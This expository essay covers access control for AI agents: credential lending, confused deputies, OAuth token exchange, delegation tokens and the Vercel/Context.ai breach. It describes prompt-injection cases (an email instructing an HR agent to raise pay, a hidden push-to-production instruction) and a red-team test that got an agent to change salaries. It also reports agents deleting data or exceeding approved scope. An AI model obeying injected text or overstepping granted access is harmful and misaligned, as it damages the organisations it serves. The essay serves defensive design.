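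The retailer could cut the connection in some cases by allowing database logins only from locked-down machines that cannot reach outside AI services and on which analysts cannot install software. That would stop most agents, but also many tools the analysts use legitimately. This restriction would be much harder to apply to a contractor who works on her own laptop.

Another objection is that some kinds of two-factor authentication make passwords awkward to share, as a contributor to *Access control use cases*, a mailing-list discussion, points out. Bob can hand Dave the fob that generates his login codes, but they can't both hold it, and a good audit system might flag Dave's logins as unusual. The same contributor suspects that a relay would suit Bob better anyway, since he could automate it completely. The fob is even less of an obstacle for an AI agent than for Dave, because the analyst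 uses her fob once in the morning and the agent then works in the session she has opened, from her usual machine.

The retailer can make it harder for the analyst to lend access to an agent, but cannot prevent it by technical means as long as the analyst can delete orders and communicate with an agent. The retailer has to rely partly on telling people not to lend their access and on noticing when they do. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp recommends replacing the hard block with "Please do not delegate", or with a policy on when to delegate, and asking people to give a reason when they break it. The owner can then read the exceptions in the logs and adjust the policy.

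Karp also shows how blocking delegation can make things worse. Someone with permission to query and update a database wants to run a query using a program she only half trusts. The safer course is to give the program only the query permission. If the system forbids her to delegate, she may give it her own credential, and the program can then make updates in her name. The retailer's analyst would be in the same position if she wanted an agent only to list the duplicates for her to review. She could not grant it `SELECT`, because the manager left out the grant option, so it would run in her session, where it would also have `DELETE`.

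The evidence for this is weaker than the reasoning. Karp cites years of consulting experience but gives no figures, and the foundation's report is hardly independent, since Karp edited it. The point about relays doesn't depend on data, because anyone can write the script. The claim that most people will obey a polite rule unless it interferes with their work is about behaviour, and it could be wrong in a company where everybody is in a hurry.

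Agent use is also hard to detect because a request that the analyst relays for an agent looks like her own. The logs therefore show only the delegations that people make openly. A retailer that wants to see who is using agents has to make open delegation easier than the workaround, for example by letting analysts set up a read-only account for an agent in a minute or two. More analysts will then use agents, including some who should not. That is a real drawback, but the retailer will at least know who they are, and read-only access will prevent their agents from deleting data in the orders table.

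Rules and detection also come too late for some harm. Miller, Donnelley and Karp argue in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* that after-the-fact controls work well only if the system already limits people to damage it can repair. Their example is a wiki. It can let strangers edit its pages because those strangers cannot alter the page history, so somebody can always restore an earlier version.

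By that standard, if the retailer keeps the old values, it could rely on a rule for corrections to orders. It should not rely on a rule to prevent anyone from deleting the whole table, which no analyst needs to do to remove duplicates. No log review would have been quick enough to stop the PocketOS deletion, and nothing could undo a disclosure of customers' addresses.

### When the agent has more access than the person

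An agent can also have more access than the person using it. Companies sometimes give an agent wide access of its own and let many people send it requests. An employee with little access may then be able to get it to do things she could not do herself. An agent that someone misleads in this way is called a confused deputy.

The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, whose story Miller, Yee and Shapiro retell in simplified form. A compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run, served many users and recorded what they owed in a file called BILL. Users could also choose a file for the compiler's debugging information. If a user chose BILL, the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging information. In Hardy's original version, the operators had given the compiler write access to a whole directory, which also held the billing file, so that it could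 update a different file there.

The compiler was supposed to be able to write to BILL, but it used the operators' access for a purpose the user had chosen. Miller, Yee and Shapiro blame this error on what they call ambient authority, which is access that a program uses without selecting it. When a program on Unix opens a file, it presents no particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. They compare this to a door that opens by itself for anyone it deems worthy.

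If Hardy's compiler had needed a separate key for each purpose, it could have used the operators' key for billing and a key from the user for debugging. A user who wanted to overwrite BILL could not have given the compiler a key to that file. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977*, a blog post about capabilities and AI agents, proposes the same remedy.

ServiceNow reportedly got a similar result in a 2025 internal security test of an HR agent that handled routine requests. Cross (2026), in *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch*, writes that the company's own team persuaded the agent to change employees' salaries. The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay records, and nothing stopped it from using that function when the testers worded their request the right way.

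The account is second-hand, since Cross is reporting what Pat Casey, ServiceNow's chief technology officer, told *Analytics India Magazine*. The article's summary also says that the agent had read access to salaries, which would not have let it change them.

Whether the agent was a confused deputy depends on whose permissions it was using, which Cross does not say. If it ran as a "Dynamic user", it could have changed a salary only if the tester could already change salaries. The agent would have gone beyond its job, but the tester would have gained no new access. If it had its own account, like ServiceNow's "AI user", a tester with no access to the pay records could have changed them through the agent, much as Hardy's user overwrote the bills.

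Limiting an agent to the access of the person asking therefore defends well against that person. But it brings back impersonation, and it doesn't protect that person from anyone else whose words reach the agent. Suppose an HR manager who can change salaries asks an agent to deal with her inbox, and an employee has emailed her instructions to raise his pay. Ibrahim and Li describe this kind of attack, called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. If the attack works, the agent becomes a confused deputy again, using the manager's access on the employee's behalf.

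Separate keys would help here only if the agent used each one solely for its proper purpose. Miller, Yee and Shapiro warn that a program that tries every key it has on a door can still become a confused deputy. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later showed formally that capabilities cannot prevent all such attacks, but are enough for programs restricted in certain ways. An agent that takes its instructions from ordinary text is difficult to restrict like this. Zhou and Zhang observe that a document may supply facts for a decision without carrying the authority to approve it, but the manager's request and the employee's email both reach the agent as text. If the agent follows the email, the pay system will record that the manager gave the employee a raise.

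## Credentials that name the agent and limit what it may do

The pay system could keep a better record if the agent had its own credential naming both the agent and the manager it was working for, an arrangement called recorded delegation. An auditor could then see that an agent had changed the salary, and the company could set the pay system to refuse salary changes from any agent. The credential could also permit less than the manager's login does.

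### Token exchange, field by field

The main published standard for issuing such a credential is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, written by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. An application sends one or two existing tokens to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and asks for a new one. The subject token represents the person on whose behalf the application is asking. The optional actor token represents whoever will be acting.

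Suppose the retailer puts its orders database behind a service that accepts these tokens. The analyst's subject token and the agent's actor token go to the retailer's authorization server, which returns a token with these contents:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.retailer.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.retailer.example",
  "exp": 1796497200,
  "sub": "analyst",
  "scope": "orders.read orders.update",
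  "act": { "sub": "cleanup_agent" }
}
```

The `iss` field names the issuer, and `aud` names the service that should accept the token. `exp` gives the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. `sub` identifies the subject, the person whose rights the agent is using, and `scope` lists the operations the token allows. `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent. The orders service can now log that `cleanup_agent` changed a row for the analyst, and it can apply rules to the agent that it doesn't apply to her.

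If the application sends only the subject token, the server cannot record a delegation. It can still issue a token that names only the analyst, which lets the agent impersonate her. The server may limit that token to a few operations, a short time or a single use. Even if the application sends both tokens, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both the analyst and the agent.

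Another field, `may_act`, comes closest to representing the right to delegate. The analyst's subject token might contain `"may_act": { "sub": "cleanup_agent" }`, which means that `cleanup_agent` may act for her. The authorization server can compare that entry with the actor token and reject requests from any other agent.

But `may_act` holds only the delegate's identity. SQL's grant option applies to one right at a time, so a database manager can let an analyst pass on the right to read but not the right to delete. `may_act` cannot limit which rights the agent receives, or require that somebody be watching while it works. Jones and colleagues also leave open how the issuer decides whom to list. The retailer's login service might list only agents that the retailer has approved, or whichever agent the analyst picks, and the field would look the same either way.

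When one agent passes work to another, the new token can contain one `act` field inside another. If `cleanup_agent` asks `address_checker` for help, the outer field names `address_checker` and the inner one names `cleanup_agent`. An auditor can read the whole history, but under the standard, services must ignore the earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request, so an agent the retailer distrusts could pass its work through one the retailer accepts. To prevent this, the authorization server would have to refuse the distrusted agent a token while it was still the current actor.

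### A delegation that the user signs

In token exchange, a server writes the record of the delegation. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user sign one. Their design uses three tokens:

- The user's ID token comes from an ordinary login. An OpenID Provider, a service such as Google that confirms people's identities to other sites, issues it.
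- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token refers to both of the others and sets out the agent's permissions, when they expire and where a service can check whether the user has withdrawn them. The user signs it digitally, so nobody else can forge or alter it.

A service checks the signature, confirms that the other two tokens are valid, and then reads the permissions. The description of the agent can matter as much as its name. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's basic credentials. The patient's records include a video, which the agent cannot process, so it bases its diagnosis on the text alone and adds a routine caveat that the doctor overlooks. A description of this limitation would have let the portal request that a person review the video.

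South and colleagues also consider how a user should state the agent's permissions. Task scoping lists the jobs an agent may do, such as drafting a financial report. Resource scoping lists the files, databases and tools it may use. They build on resource scoping because ordinary software can enforce "this folder is read-only" without interpreting anything. A user could write that the agent may work in Project Alpha's directories but not in the financial folders. A language model would turn this into formal rules, which the user would check before approving.

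South and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses. The model may mistranslate, and the user may miss the mistake. People who see too many approval requests start approving them without reading them. The OpenID Provider can also track which services each agent visits. The paper leaves testing the translation step to future work, so it doesn't show how many errors users would catch.

The more serious problem for the retailer is that the signature proves what the analyst delegated, but not that she was entitled to delegate it. In the paper's opening example, an agent books its user's holiday using her own calendar and money, so her consent is nearly all the permission needed. The orders service would also need evidence of the retailer's consent.

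### Passing on less, holding less and taking it back

Some tokens can only lose permissions as they pass from one agent to the next, a property called attenuation. In their November 2026 survey of recent research on access control for agents, Zhou and Zhang mention a system called CAPMAS that gets this property by using tokens called macaroons. The service creates a macaroon and signs it with a secret key. Anyone holding the token can add a restriction, such as "read only", and compute a new signature from the old signature and the restriction. The holder then passes on the longer token with only the new signature. The next agent can add more restrictions but cannot remove any, because it would need an earlier signature, which it cannot work out from the later one. The service still has the secret key, so it can recompute the whole series of signatures and check every restriction.

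`cleanup_agent` could use a macaroon to give `address_checker` read-only access without contacting the retailer, and `address_checker` could not turn that access into permission to update. But this narrowing, called attenuation, only guarantees that permissions never grow, so if the first token was too broad, every later one may be too. CAPMAS and some similar systems choose the initial scope by matching it to the meaning of the task, and that choice may depend on a model.

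Separate tokens also don't limit the total, so two agents that may each buy one item can buy two between them. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the allowance before using it. Checking the remaining allowance and reserving some of it must happen in a single step, or two agents could both reserve the last item.

Another approach keeps the credential away from the agent. In a system called SUDP, the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A separate program, the custodian, holds the credential, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation. At PocketOS, a custodian could have held the Railway token and used it only to manage domains. The agent's attempt to delete a volume would not have matched any approval. This would have helped only if PocketOS had moved the token out of the file where the agent found it, and people tend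 to forget about credentials they have left in files.

Taking access back from a chain of agents is hard because token exchange creates no lasting connection between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the analyst's token does not automatically cancel the agent's, although a system can add that feature. Short token lifetimes limit the damage, and one example in the standard uses a token that lasts a minute.

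Agents can also work for several people at once. Suppose the analyst and the finance manager have both delegated work to `address_checker`, and the analyst withdraws. Cutting off the agent would interrupt the finance manager's work. VERA, another system in the survey, represents delegations as a network whose links can be removed one at a time. An agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to that agent. Here, `address_checker` should keep only the access that the finance manager could give it.

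### Where the standards stand

The IETF has published a specification for token exchange, but most of its newer work on agents is still in drafts. Anyone may submit a draft, and it has no formal standing unless a working group adopts it. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is further along than most. The WIMSE working group, which works on how programs identify themselves across different systems, has adopted it and now develops it under the name AIMS.

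Kasselman and colleagues, who work for companies including OpenAI, Okta and Amazon Web Services, describe how to apply existing standards to agents without defining a new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, written by people involved in their draft, argues for this approach: "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap."

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports "fundamental mismatches" between what agents need and what OAuth 2.0 and its common extensions provide. More narrowly, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that no specification sets out a consistent way to use the `act` field across different kinds of token. If the retailer's agents use another company's systems, that company's software may therefore not recognise the agent's name in the place where the retailer put it. The April version of McGuinness's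 draft expired on 1 November.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) would combine several OAuth extensions so that a system could keep evidence of the user's consent and trace a delegation through several agents. Campbell and co-authors from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations wrote *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) for agents that act on their own behalf. It would spare administrators from setting up each agent separately, but it doesn't cover agents acting for a user.

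The IETF's OAuth group spent part of the autumn discussing whether its long-standing assumptions still hold for agents. Flanagan warns in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that a proposal's appearance on that agenda does not mean it has been accepted. At IETF 127 in San Francisco, agents came up in the OAuth and WIMSE groups and in a separate session on delegation and traceability, according to Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026).

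The OpenID Foundation, the industry body behind the login standard that South and colleagues extend, is also working on agents. One input to that work is AAuth, a proposal by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard. Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White independently produced a different proposal, also called AAuth, which would extend OAuth.

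NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February concept paper, it asked how to handle delegation to agents, and in August it published a blog post arguing that agents need a strong identity foundation, but neither document is a standard.

Many developers already connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which relies on OAuth. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, the version released in July 2026 made six refinements to the protocol's authorization, in areas such as discovery, validation and long-running work. Zhou and Zhang describe MCP's scopes as coarse. Such scopes would let a service distinguish reading from writing more easily than an order for one customer from an order for another.

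### Combining the limits

Whatever its format, a token carries a list of permissions that somebody has to choose. One way to choose them is to keep only the permissions that pass four tests:

agent's permissions = user's permissions ∩ what the owner lets users delegate ∩ what the task needs ∩ the ceiling set for agents

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so a permission must appear on all four lists. Suppose the analyst has seven permissions. She can read, update and delete both orders and customer records, and she can read payroll. The retailer lets its analysts delegate three of these permissions: reading orders, reading customer records and updating orders. The analyst asks the agent to mark duplicate orders, which requires reading and updating orders. The retailer's ceiling lets agents read and update but never delete.

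| Permission | User holds it | Owner lets users delegate it | Task needs it | Ceiling allows it | Agent gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Update orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete orders | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Read customers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Update customers | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Delete customers | Yes | No | No | No | No |
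| Read payroll | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

The agent gets two permissions. If it impersonated the analyst without restriction, it would get all seven of hers, including the one to read her colleagues' pay.

The ceiling removes no permissions in this example, because the other tests already exclude deletion, but it guards against mistakes. Suppose the analyst asks the agent to delete the duplicates instead of marking them. The task now needs permission to read and delete orders, but she may not delegate deletion, so the agent can only list the duplicates for her. If a manager later made deletion delegable without thinking about agents, the ceiling would still prevent the agent from deleting orders.

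The rule's weakness is that it treats permissions one at a time. An agent might properly have permission to read customer records and to send email, but still should not email the records to anyone. To prevent this, a system has to keep track of what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang cite one such system, Bounded Agents, that uses a session's history to reject forbidden combinations of actions.

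### Checking the chain at each request

In their June 2026 paper, *Overlaying Governance*, Huawei researchers Ibrahim and Li build a similar intersection into the access check itself. They object that a token's contents stay fixed after a server issues it, while an agent keeps changing its plans and bringing in other agents. They prefer to check current conditions at every request.

Their system stores that state as a network of relations, such as "Alice may view this folder" and "Alice delegates to the planner". An agent may view a document only if it has an active session in the part of the organisation that the document belongs to, and a chain of delegations leads to the agent from a person who may view the document. A link in the chain can carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a requirement to be on the office network.

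In the paper's example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an agent that reads documents. The reading agent opens a design document containing a hidden instruction to push the project's code to production. The instruction may fool the agent, but the attempt fails because the agent has no delegation for the code. This works only if every route to the code goes through the delegation check and the reading agent's delegation covers reading alone. Ibrahim and Li leave it to the policy's designer to define how permissions narrow along a chain.

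The "overlay" in the title refers to adding these rules on top of an organisation's existing ones. Ibrahim and Li prove that no person gains or loses a permission as a result. They also prove that whenever the system gives an agent a permission, some person holds that permission, a valid chain connects that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the right place. If Alice withdraws her delegation and no one else's delegation supports the agent, it loses access at the next check.

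Their tests measured the speed of checks with and without the agent rules, using artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. The Slack data had up to 1,200 users, and the Google Drive data had up to 1,000 users and about 786,000 relations. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds even in the largest case. The average check took up to 2.2 times as long with the agent rules, because a minority of checks became much slower. These results show that the checks are fast enough for an organisation to run on every request. The tests involved no live agents or attacks, so the case for the checks' safety rests on the proofs.

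The proofs don't cover what the owner lets users delegate. They require a person who holds the permission, and the retailer's analyst qualifies because the analyst can delete orders. Whoever installs the overlay chooses which permissions agents can receive, and could exclude deletion. That choice limits every agent, but it doesn't determine which users may delegate the remaining permissions.

The person at the start of the chain also may not be the one the agent is working for. Suppose Alice and Bob both delegate to the same agent, and only Alice may view a certain file. If the agent has a session in the right place, the check can succeed because of Alice's delegation while the agent is answering Bob, which makes the agent a confused deputy. An organisation could avoid this by giving each user's agent a separate identity.

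### What no token settles

Somebody has to decide what the owner lets users delegate, and software that applies the decision cannot check whether the right person made it. Zhou and Zhang describe a system that queries a source about whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Restricting the answer makes it easy to process, but the source may have had no right to give it. The retailer's list of delegable permissions could be just as easy to process even if an administrator had guessed what to put on it. The finance team, which has an equal say over the orders table, might never have seen it.

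A credential can omit a limit that the user properly approved. Zhou and Zhang imagine a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob. If P is the set of effects the user approved and E is the set the controls allow, a system preserves the approval only when E ⊆ P, meaning that everything in E is also in P. Delivery to Bob is in E but not in P. Checking this condition requires an accurate description of what each tool does, including effects that aren't evident from its name.

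The intersection rule also does not test whether the task itself is legitimate. Suppose the analyst asks an agent to find out where her former boyfriend has moved. He once bought a lamp from the retailer, so the task needs permission to read customer records, which she may delegate and which the ceiling allows. The agent gets only that permission, but the request still abuses it. A record of the delegation would at least show who made the request. Some systems check whether each of an agent's steps serves its user's task, but Zhou and Zhang call this a test of relevance, not "an independent grant of authority".

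The permissions a task needs also depend on the agent's plan. For example, an agent needs permission to send records to a hosted service only if its plan uses that service. Cutting permissions to fit that plan won't show that the agent could have processed the records locally. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent first look for a good enough plan within the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. The agent may need to explore before it can compare plans, so they suggest approving limited exploration first. Sometimes no plan clearly needs the least access. One may use more sensitive data inside the company while another sends less sensitive data outside, and the retailer has to decide which is worse.

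Withdrawing a permission stops the agent from reading anything further, but it does not erase the agent's notes or retrieve a file it has already sent. A research system called Fides tracks labels that mark data as confidential and stay with it as the agent works. Fides can stop a customer's address from leaving through a tool it controls, but it cannot enforce the label once an outside service has the address.

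Circumstances can also change between an approval and the action it covers. A message may wait in a queue while its recipient changes jobs. A purchase may time out, leaving the agent unsure whether it went through. Conventional software can retry with the same reference number, which lets the seller recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead split the order or try another tool, so the second attempt no longer matches the first. Zhou and Zhang recommend recording which version of an approval each pending action relies on, checking whether that approval still stands, and counting an uncertain purchase against the limit until someone confirms whether it went through. They propose these as research directions and do not test them.

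Those records would show whether the analyst had withdrawn her approval, but she can't withdraw it while she is asleep, even if the agent does something that would have made her do so. Suppose she approved a plan to mark about forty duplicate orders, and overnight the agent adopts a looser definition of "duplicate" that matches nine thousand. The service will accept every change because the agent's token allows it to update orders.

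## Who can approve an agent in a workplace or a repository

The analyst cannot supervise a token while she sleeps, so a lot depends on who approved it beforehand. In many companies, only the analyst herself approved it, by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen.

### What one click grants

Suppose an employee wants an AI office tool to write a weekly sales report. When she starts to connect the tool to her work Google account, a consent screen shows the tool's name, the account, and the permissions she would be granting, such as reading her email or editing and deleting her files. She can allow this or cancel.

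Each item on the list stands for one or more scopes. The widest scope for Google Drive covers every file her account can open, including budgets the finance team has shared with her. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna et al., 2026) describes a similar arrangement for apps that connect to Microsoft 365. A "delegated permission" lets an app reach whatever the signed-in user can reach. An "application permission" works without a signed-in user and may open every mailbox in the company, so it usually needs an administrator's approval. A scope's reach isn't obvious from its name. `User.Read` lets an app read her own profile, while `User.Read.All` lets it read everybody's.

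Some screens let the user refuse individual permissions. Google (2025) introduced this for web apps and add-ons built with its scripting tool, so a user can let a script use her spreadsheets but not her forms. Other screens show much less. Longo and colleagues tried three ways of installing the Wikipedia app for Microsoft 365, and only the one through Teams gave the user any information about permissions. They found more than 8,000 apps but could obtain both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Some of the others request no permissions, so they had none to list. But for apps in Microsoft's main marketplace, the researchers had to install each one in a test company to learn what access it would get.

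When the analyst clicks "Allow", Google gives the tool two tokens. An access token usually works for an hour, and a refresh token lets the tool fetch new access tokens without her. Unified.to's developer guide *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists events that end a refresh token, including six months without use, withdrawal by the user, and a password change if the token covers Gmail. An agent that writes a weekly report uses its token too often to reach the six-month limit. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a new password cancels tokens only for certain products, chiefly mail, so a tool that only reads her files may keep its access. The permission she gave for one report can therefore last for years.

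### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other businesses. On 19 April 2026 it announced that an attacker had got into its internal systems, starting from an AI tool that one of its employees used.

In June 2025, Context.ai launched Context AI Office Suite, which used AI agents to make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context wrote that at least one employee of Vercel, which was not a customer, had signed up with a company account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

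The attacker got that permission through Context. Around February 2026, Lumma Stealer, malware that copies passwords and tokens, infected a Context employee's computer. The security firm Hudson Rock found that the employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, according to Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool*. In March the attacker entered Context's cloud systems and took tokens belonging to users of the office suite. Context noticed the intrusion, hired investigators and shut those systems down. It learned only in April, with Vercel's help, that the attacker had probably taken the tokens too.

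The attacker used one token to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, the company account for mail, files and calendars. From there the attacker took over the employee's Vercel account and moved into internal systems, though Vercel (2026) has published few details of how. The attacker then read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program loads when it runs and often include database passwords and keys for other services. Customers could protect a variable by marking it as sensitive. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) points out that new variables were non-sensitive by default, although Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, spoke of a capability to "designate" variables as non-sensitive.

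Vercel told what it called a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials, and later found a small number of other affected accounts. One customer reported that OpenAI had warned them about a leaked key on 10 April, nine days before the announcement. The customer said they had stored the key only at Vercel. That is a single report, and it doesn't show that Vercel already knew. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

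The theft was a crime, but it followed an earlier mistake. The employee could connect the account to Context with a click, but Vercel had the right to decide whether an outside company should have standing access to its mail and files. Neither company has mentioned Vercel approving the connection. If Vercel had told its staff they could connect any tools they liked, the employee had the right to delegate access, and the policy was the mistake. Otherwise, the employee gave access without authority, as the retailer's analyst would if she connected her office tool without asking.

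Vercel's settings also "appear to have allowed" the grant, according to Context, which had an incentive to share the blame. The claim is plausible because Google, by default, lets a company's employees sign in to any outside app and give it any data that an administrator hasn't restricted. Vercel could have had the settings Context describes without ever opening the relevant page. That default would explain why nothing stopped the employee, but it isn't evidence that Vercel had considered Context and approved it.

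The theft would have been a crime even if Vercel's board had approved Context. Approval alone would not have prevented it, although an administrator might have limited the damage by granting fewer scopes. If the Context employee had never looked for Roblox cheats, the grant would have been just as questionable, but probably nobody would have noticed it. As far as anyone has reported, Context's agents did nothing wrong. The attacker used a token meant to let an agent act for its user, and Vercel's customers, who may never have heard of Context, had to replace their keys.

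### How administrators take the decision back

Microsoft Entra manages logins and permissions for companies that use Microsoft 365. An employee can approve an app for her own account (user consent), or an administrator can approve it for the organisation (administrator consent). Until the middle of 2025, employees could by default connect outside apps to their files and the company's shared sites. Microsoft (2025) scheduled a change to that default for July and August, requiring employees to ask an administrator.

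Mail, calendars, and Teams chats and meetings followed in October and November, under the plan in Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025). Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* confirms that both changes took effect, since it lists all of these among the permissions that employees cannot grant by default. Microsoft (2026) scheduled contacts and tasks for June and July 2026. Microsoft's instructions for configuring user consent still give mailbox access as an example of something employees can approve by default, so administrators may come across this older advice.

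The new default doesn't apply to companies that had chosen their own consent policy, and it exempts popular mail programs such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird. Permissions that employees gave earlier also keep working, so somebody who connected an AI tool to her mailbox in May 2025 may still be using it today without any administrator having looked at it.

Google Workspace starts from the opposite default but gives administrators similar controls. They can block an app, trust it with everything, confine it to services they haven't restricted, or let it request only the scopes they pick. The last option comes closest to the ceiling in the intersection rule. Administrators can also restrict a whole service, such as Calendar, and Google then revokes the existing tokens of apps they haven't trusted. If, before the theft, a Vercel administrator had restricted the services that the employee had let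 Context use, Google would have cancelled the employee's grant.

Google's controls for agents themselves are coarser. An administrator who adds an agent to the management list can either block it or keep the default setting, "trusted", which lets the agent request access to all Workspace data (Google, *Manage Gemini Enterprise agents for Workspace users*). In *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026), Google announced a central page for such settings, aimed especially at companies with strict security requirements.

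Employees who run into a block can ask for an exception. In Microsoft's system, the analyst would see a notice that she needs an administrator's approval, type a reason and submit it. Entra emails the reviewers, and one of them decides. Somebody in the highest administrative role must first switch this queue on, according to Microsoft's *Configure admin consent workflow*. Reviewers can't approve everything, and only people in that highest role can approve application permissions for Microsoft's main data service. Employees can ask again after a denial, but not once the app is blocked, as Microsoft's *Review admin consent requests* explains. Google added a queue in August 2025 that is on by default, according to its *Approval workflow for enterprise users to request access to unconfigured apps* (2025).

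An approval usually covers more people than the one who asked. At Microsoft it can apply to the whole company, and at Google to a whole organisational unit, such as a department. The analyst's request for help with a sales report may therefore open the tool to hundreds of colleagues with quite different files. The administrator approves an app and its permissions without deciding what jobs it may do or whether anyone has to supervise it. The same permission to read files covers both a tool that summarises one document when the analyst clicks a button and an agent that works through her whole drive overnight.

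An administrator's approval also doesn't mean that the finance team, or anyone else with an equal say over the data, has agreed. The administrator can speak for them only if the retailer has given her that job. A company could name an owner for each important data source and send requests for it to that person, but then more people would have to handle each request.

### What approval costs

Delay is the most obvious drawback. *Fix admin approval error*, a guide from Nylas, whose customers connect apps to Microsoft accounts, breaks the request into five steps and identifies the administrator's review as the slow one. A request can also expire before anybody looks at it. Microsoft doesn't assign old requests to new reviewers, so the analyst's request may still be assigned to someone who has moved to another job.

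Meanwhile, she still has a sales report to write. She could download the files and upload them to the tool by hand, or let an agent work in a browser where she has already logged in. Neither involves a consent screen, so the administrator's controls over app permissions don't prevent either. Karp's objection to blocking delegation applies here too, because she would be replacing a grant the retailer could see with a workaround hidden from it. That is a good reason to answer requests quickly, but not to let every employee approve full access to their own mailbox.

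Rubber-stamping is harder to fix. The best evidence concerns people who approve an agent's individual actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruiting them in August and September 2026, mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't. Wu and colleagues did not seek a representative sample, and the developers reported their own habits, which people tend to describe too favorably.

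*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, gives a reason for this behaviour. Participants said they became less careful over time. They approved familiar requests with little scrutiny, and sometimes didn't check at all when a deadline was close. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect fatigue rather than trust in the agent, which matters for any product that stops asking for permission after repeated approvals.

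Approval prompts can fail to prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't tell the user what she needed to know. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the command runs whatever the file contains. Since every report involves harm, the study can't show how often approval works.

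Agent companies have concluded that people should approve fewer actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarises what several of them told the US government. Anthropic and Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a central weakness, and Microsoft argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. All three sell agents, which are more attractive when they interrupt less, but the studies support them on this point. Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically more often but interrupted the agent more often as well, so some may be supervising differently rather than less.

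An administrator sees far fewer requests than a developer, but each one covers much more. If she gets forty requests a week for harmless calendar tools, she will probably read a request for full access to everyone's mail less carefully than she should. Microsoft's recent defaults partly fit this reasoning, because they let employees decide on minor permissions but require an administrator to approve access to files, mail and chats.

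### How many agents run without approval

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 people who make IT and security decisions in their organisations. Seventy per cent said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten would let an agent change a production environment without anyone checking its work. About a quarter had seen an agent connect to a system without security approval during the past year, and about as many had seen one start an action nobody had approved.

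These figures are managers' answers rather than measurements from logs, and the article's commentary comes from an executive at Illumio, a security company that benefits when customers worry about agents. The last two figures may also be too low. Although 84% of the managers said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, only 49% said they could audit every action an agent takes, so the rest may have agents they haven't noticed.

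The survey asked respondents for the two main controls on AI, and the fewest chose an explicit list of what an agent may do. Raghu Nandakumara, the Illumio executive, explained that nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has made an agent useful, so organisations plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The retailer gave its analysts broad rights in much the same way.

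### Roles in a code repository

Agents have become common in code repositories, which store a project's source code and its history. Wu and colleagues cite a large survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

On GitHub, the best-known host, work happens on branches, which are parallel versions of the code. The branch called `main` usually holds the version that the company runs. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another. If an organisation owns the repository, everyone who works on it has a role:

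| Role | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Viewing and copying the code, reporting problems, proposing changes from a separate copy | Changing the repository itself |
| Write | Pushing changes to branches, approving and merging pull requests, publishing releases | Changing settings or deciding who has access |
| Maintain | The same, plus some everyday settings | Giving people access, changing protection rules, deleting the repository |
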